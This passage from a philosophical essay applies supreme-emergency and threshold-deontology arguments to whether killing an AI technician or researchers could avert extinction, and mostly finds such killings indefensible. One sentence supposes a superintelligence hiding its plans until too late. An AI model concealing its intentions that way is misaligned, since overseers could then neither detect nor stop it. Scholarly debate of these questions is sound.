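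McPherson's own reason for the prohibition is that human life is sacred, or at least worthy of reverence, which he thinks people can perceive without belonging to a religion. He draws on Anscombe's later remark that murder wrongs its victim first of all. The official would wrong the technician by killing her, even if everyone else were grateful. This is a better basis for the rule than attachment to a post, because it concerns the technician herself. It also explains why reverence for life needn't mean preserving as many lives as possible, just as someone who values trust doesn't betray one friend so that five other people will keep their promises.

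But reverence for human life also seems to count against letting all of it end. McPherson suggests that an atheist could base this reverence on Thomas Nagel's idea that the universe gradually becomes aware of itself through beings like us. On that view, extinction would be an even greater loss, because that awareness would end too, at least on Earth.

### Walzer's supreme emergency

The most famous exception to civilian immunity comes from Walzer's discussion of Britain in 1940. France had fallen, a Nazi victory seemed close, and bombers were almost Britain's only means of hurting Germany. Walzer argued, with some hesitation, that Britain was permitted to bomb German cities deliberately because it faced a supreme emergency. *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys* (Sandin, 2008) treats the supreme emergency doctrine as a form of threshold deontology, the view that moral prohibitions hold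 until the harm of keeping them passes some very high level.

Walzer counts an emergency as supreme only if the danger is imminent and of an "unusual and horrifying kind". He later defined a supreme emergency as a threat to a community's deepest values and collective survival. He thought Britain no longer had this excuse for bombing German civilians once the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and Germany was unlikely to win. Most of the German civilians killed by the bombing died after that. He also denied that the exception covered Hiroshima.

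The liberal philosopher John Rawls reached the same two verdicts in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), where he quoted Churchill's warning that defeat would sink the whole world into a new Dark Age. An essay in the American online journal Public Discourse uses Rawls to support Geach's case. It argues that without an appeal to God's commands and promises, a statesman has no secular argument that shows Rawls was wrong about 1940, and that refuting him would require showing that the universe is providentially ordered.

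The history of the bombing supports the exception less than Rawls suggests. In 1941 a British government study of aerial photographs found that only about one in three of the crews who reported attacking their targets had come within five miles of them. Leaders who felt that they had no other weapon overestimated what bombing could do.

Sandin asks whether Walzer's doctrine could apply without an enemy. He imagines farmers whose animals are about to produce a flu that will nearly wipe out other communities. The farmers don't know this, and the only remedy is to isolate them by force or give them dangerous drugs. He concludes that a version of the doctrine would seem to cover the case, because a community's survival is at stake whether or not anyone means harm, but he very much doubts that the doctrine is defensible. Extinction through AI would probably also lack an attacker in the ordinary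 sense, since developers who caused it would be reckless rather than hostile.

The doctrine of supreme emergency fits the technician less well than the farmers, because she does not belong to the group that poses the threat. Sandin cites the philosopher Daniel Statman as saying that people usually apply the doctrine to members of that group. But the only worse disaster Walzer names is "the destruction of humanity itself", and if he permits killing German children to save Britain, he can hardly forbid sacrificing the technician to save humanity.

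His one limit is that an emergency measure must not cause something worse than the danger it is meant to avert. Sandin points out that this is hard to know, and recalls that the scientists who built the first atomic bomb had to calculate whether it might ignite the atmosphere. In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, Jeremy Waldron asks whether an enemy may use the exception too. Either the exception is a privilege for one's own side, or either side in a war may bomb the other's children when it is losing badly enough.

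### Where a threshold would lie

The legal philosopher Michael Moore gave threshold deontology its best-known defence in a 1989 essay on torture. He holds that some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm, but that a sufficiently terrible outcome can override the prohibition. Larry Alexander replied in 2000 that any such threshold must be arbitrary. Suppose it is 1,000 lives. Killing one innocent person to save 999 others would be murder, but it would become permissible if one more person entered the danger, so the 999 would have a reason to drag someone in.

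Moore compares asking how many deaths would lift the prohibition to asking how many stones make a heap. Nobody can name the number, but heaps exist. This fairly answers the complaint that the threshold is blurred, but it doesn't explain why the number of lives at stake should count for nothing below the threshold and a great deal above it. A threshold deontologist could instead say that the wrong of killing has a very large but finite weight, so that nothing changes suddenly at the threshold. He would then be weighing lives in every case, and would differ from a consequentialist only in how heavily he counts a killing.

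A better reply is to give a reason for where the threshold lies. Sandin describes Christopher Toner's proposal that a moral rule gives way when keeping it would tend to destroy "the institution of morality itself". Extinction clearly meets that condition. It also crosses any threshold set as a number of lives, since a threshold higher than the number of people alive could never be reached and would amount to an absolute prohibition. So a threshold deontologist should accept that the official may kill the technician.

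It is much less clear what he should say when extinction is only probable. He could apply his threshold to expected lives.

| Threshold in expected lives | Cut in extinction risk needed to reach it |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.012 percentage points |
| 100 million | 1.2 percentage points |
| 1 billion | 12.2 percentage points |

A threshold of a million lives saved in expectation would permit a murder that lowered the probability of catastrophe by one in 8,200. Since war, disease and asteroids always pose some risk to humanity, the emergency would never end. A threshold of a billion would rule out any killing if the survey median is right, because removing the entire 10% risk would save only 820 million lives in expectation. The choice of threshold therefore determines whether killing to reduce AI risk could be permitted on that estimate, and nobody has a principled way to choose.

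Alternatively, he could require that the catastrophe be nearly certain without the killing and that the killing be nearly certain to prevent it. This fits the reason for having a threshold better, because Walzer's exception is for people facing an imminent disaster, not people who could cut a risk by one percentage point. Near-certainty has no sharp boundary either, but requiring it rules out every killing that anyone has proposed as a way to stop AI. If Yudkowsky is right that a superintelligence would hide its plans until it was too late to stop it, this threshold would almost never permit a killing.

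### Doing wrong and admitting it

Some writers accept that a leader may have to break the rule, without claiming that breaking it is right. Walzer says that overriding a prohibition "leaves guilt behind", so a leader may have to do something for which others can justly blame him. Bellamy (2022), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, holds that no emergency overrides the immunity of non-combatants, but reports the philosopher Brian Orend's view that such emergencies are moral tragedies.

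Thomas Nagel took a similar position in "War and Massacre", published in 1972, during the Vietnam War. He thinks that absolute prohibitions rest on what we owe to the person in front of us. Someone who attacks another person should be able to justify it to her by something about her, such as the gun she is aiming. Nobody could justify Hiroshima to its victims in this way. The official could tell the technician something Truman could not have told them, that she will die tonight in any case, along with everyone she loves. But that reason doesn't come from anything she has done or threatens to do. Nagel also accepts that the harm from keeping the rule can become overwhelming, and he concludes that someone may face a situation where every course is wrong.

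The American Protestant theologian Reinhold Niebuhr thought political life is always somewhat like this. He held that Christian love is the highest standard but that nobody can govern by it directly, because groups are selfish and justice requires coercion. Responsible people therefore choose the lesser evil and rely on God's forgiveness. He used this argument against Christian pacifists in 1940, but he did not approve of everything that worked. In 1946 he belonged to a church commission that condemned the surprise atomic bombings as morally indefensible. He also warned that nations present their own interests as everyone's, which is a good reason to doubt a superpower that offers to save humanity by attacking its chief competitor.

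Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a German Lutheran pastor, had to make such a decision. He joined a group in military intelligence that was plotting against Hitler, and the Nazis hanged him in April 1945. In his unfinished *Ethics*, he argues that a responsible person may have to take on guilt for the sake of others, and that refusing in order to stay innocent puts one's own innocence above a neighbour's need. He finds it grotesque that Kant would tell the truth to a murderer who is looking for Kant's friend. But Bonhoeffer also holds that someone who breaks the law this way can't turn the exception into a principle or declare himself justified, and leaves the judgement to God.

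Bonhoeffer's view avoids Anscombe's charge of corruption better than the threshold view does, because he does not say in advance that murder is sometimes permissible. But if the official ought to kill the technician, it is unclear what he is guilty of, and if he ought not to, confessing afterwards doesn't help her. A Catholic moralist would add that nobody can sincerely repent of an act while he is still planning to do it. Bonhoeffer's example also doesn't cover the technician. Hitler was responsible for the crimes that the plotters wanted to stop, so killing him raised the old question of whether tyrants may be killed, and even Suárez might have allowed it. Killing AI researchers or a sleeping technician is much harder to defend, and citing Bonhoeffer doesn't justify it.

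### Is refusing a way of killing?

Nagel and Bonhoeffer disagree with the Catholic tradition about whether someone who keeps the rule is guilty, as well as someone who breaks it. If both are guilty, an official who refuses to kill one person to save 8.2 billion is guilty of their deaths.

The philosopher James Rachels argued in 1975 that letting someone die can be as bad as killing. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but finds that his cousin has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. Jones seems just as wicked as Smith. But Jones could have saved the boy by lifting him out of the water, whereas the official can save humanity only by killing somebody. His inaction resembles that of a surgeon who refuses to cut up a healthy visitor to provide organs for five patients, and hardly anyone thinks that this surgeon has killed the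 five.

It's hard to see how raising the number of lives at stake from five to 8.2 billion could turn a refusal into a killing, but it could still make the refusal wrong. If the official refuses, people who think he must act can say that he failed in his duty on the largest possible scale without calling him a murderer.

Bernard Williams gave the best-known reason for distinguishing what we do from what we fail to prevent. In his 1973 example, a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams objects to the utilitarian idea that, if he refused, Jim would be responsible for the twenty deaths in the same way as for his own acts. The captain would be their killer, and a theory that treats Jim as only a channel between the captain's plans and their results leaves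 no room for Jim's integrity, meaning the commitments that make his actions his own.

Williams was not an absolutist, though absolutists like to cite him. He thought Jim probably should shoot, and complained only that utilitarians find the answer obvious. His point about the captain is also weaker if the danger comes from an asteroid or from a system that nobody meant to be lethal. Augustine's reply that each person answers for his own sins is likewise strongest when another sinner is responsible for the deaths.

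Concern for one's own clean hands is also somewhat suspicious, which is why Geach's imagined critic speaks of "precious integrity". McPherson's account answers this by grounding the rule in the victim, so that the official refuses for the technician's sake, whatever happens to his own conscience. Obeying the rule also doesn't keep his hands clean in other situations. Neu argues in *The supreme emergency of war* that Walzer was mistaken to reserve dirty hands for intended killing, because someone with moral reasons to do what will foreseeably kill innocent people already faces a supreme emergency. A government that bombs a staffed data center under the rules of double effect should not think its hands much cleaner than those of Walzer's Churchill.

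### Drastic prevention without murder

An absolutist who refuses to murder still has a duty to protect people by every permissible means, and these means can be extreme. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a case for some of them in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys any civilisation that discovers it. For example, if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, cities could not have survived for long.

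Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology devastation becomes almost certain unless the world leaves its present condition. In that condition, states have limited power to stop crimes in advance, global governance is weak, and a few people are willing to do terrible things. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity. One remedy he considers is surveillance of everyone on Earth, through a device worn round the neck that streams video and sound to computers and human monitors. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true or that anyone should build this system now, and he admits that such powers might produce a permanent tyranny.

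Critics have emphasized that last danger because the tyranny might be as hard to escape as the catastrophe. In "The Fragile World Hypothesis" (2020), David Manheim argues that societies can also collapse without any black ball, because their systems have grown too complex and interdependent. A single worldwide monitoring system would add to this danger by making everyone depend on it.

None of the moralists discussed here has judged Bostrom's proposal, but under their rules it isn't murder, and surveillance as such is not on the Council's list. So an absolutist can't reject it by citing the prohibition that protects the technician. He would have to ask whether the danger is serious enough, who has authority over the whole world, and whether a less drastic measure would be enough. The worry in section 208 of *Magnifica Humanitas* also applies, since the scheme is justified entirely by "security".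 The prohibition on arbitrary imprisonment sets one firm limit. Police could arrest a man they caught assembling a bomb, but they could not detain someone because a computer had predicted that he would one day want to build one.
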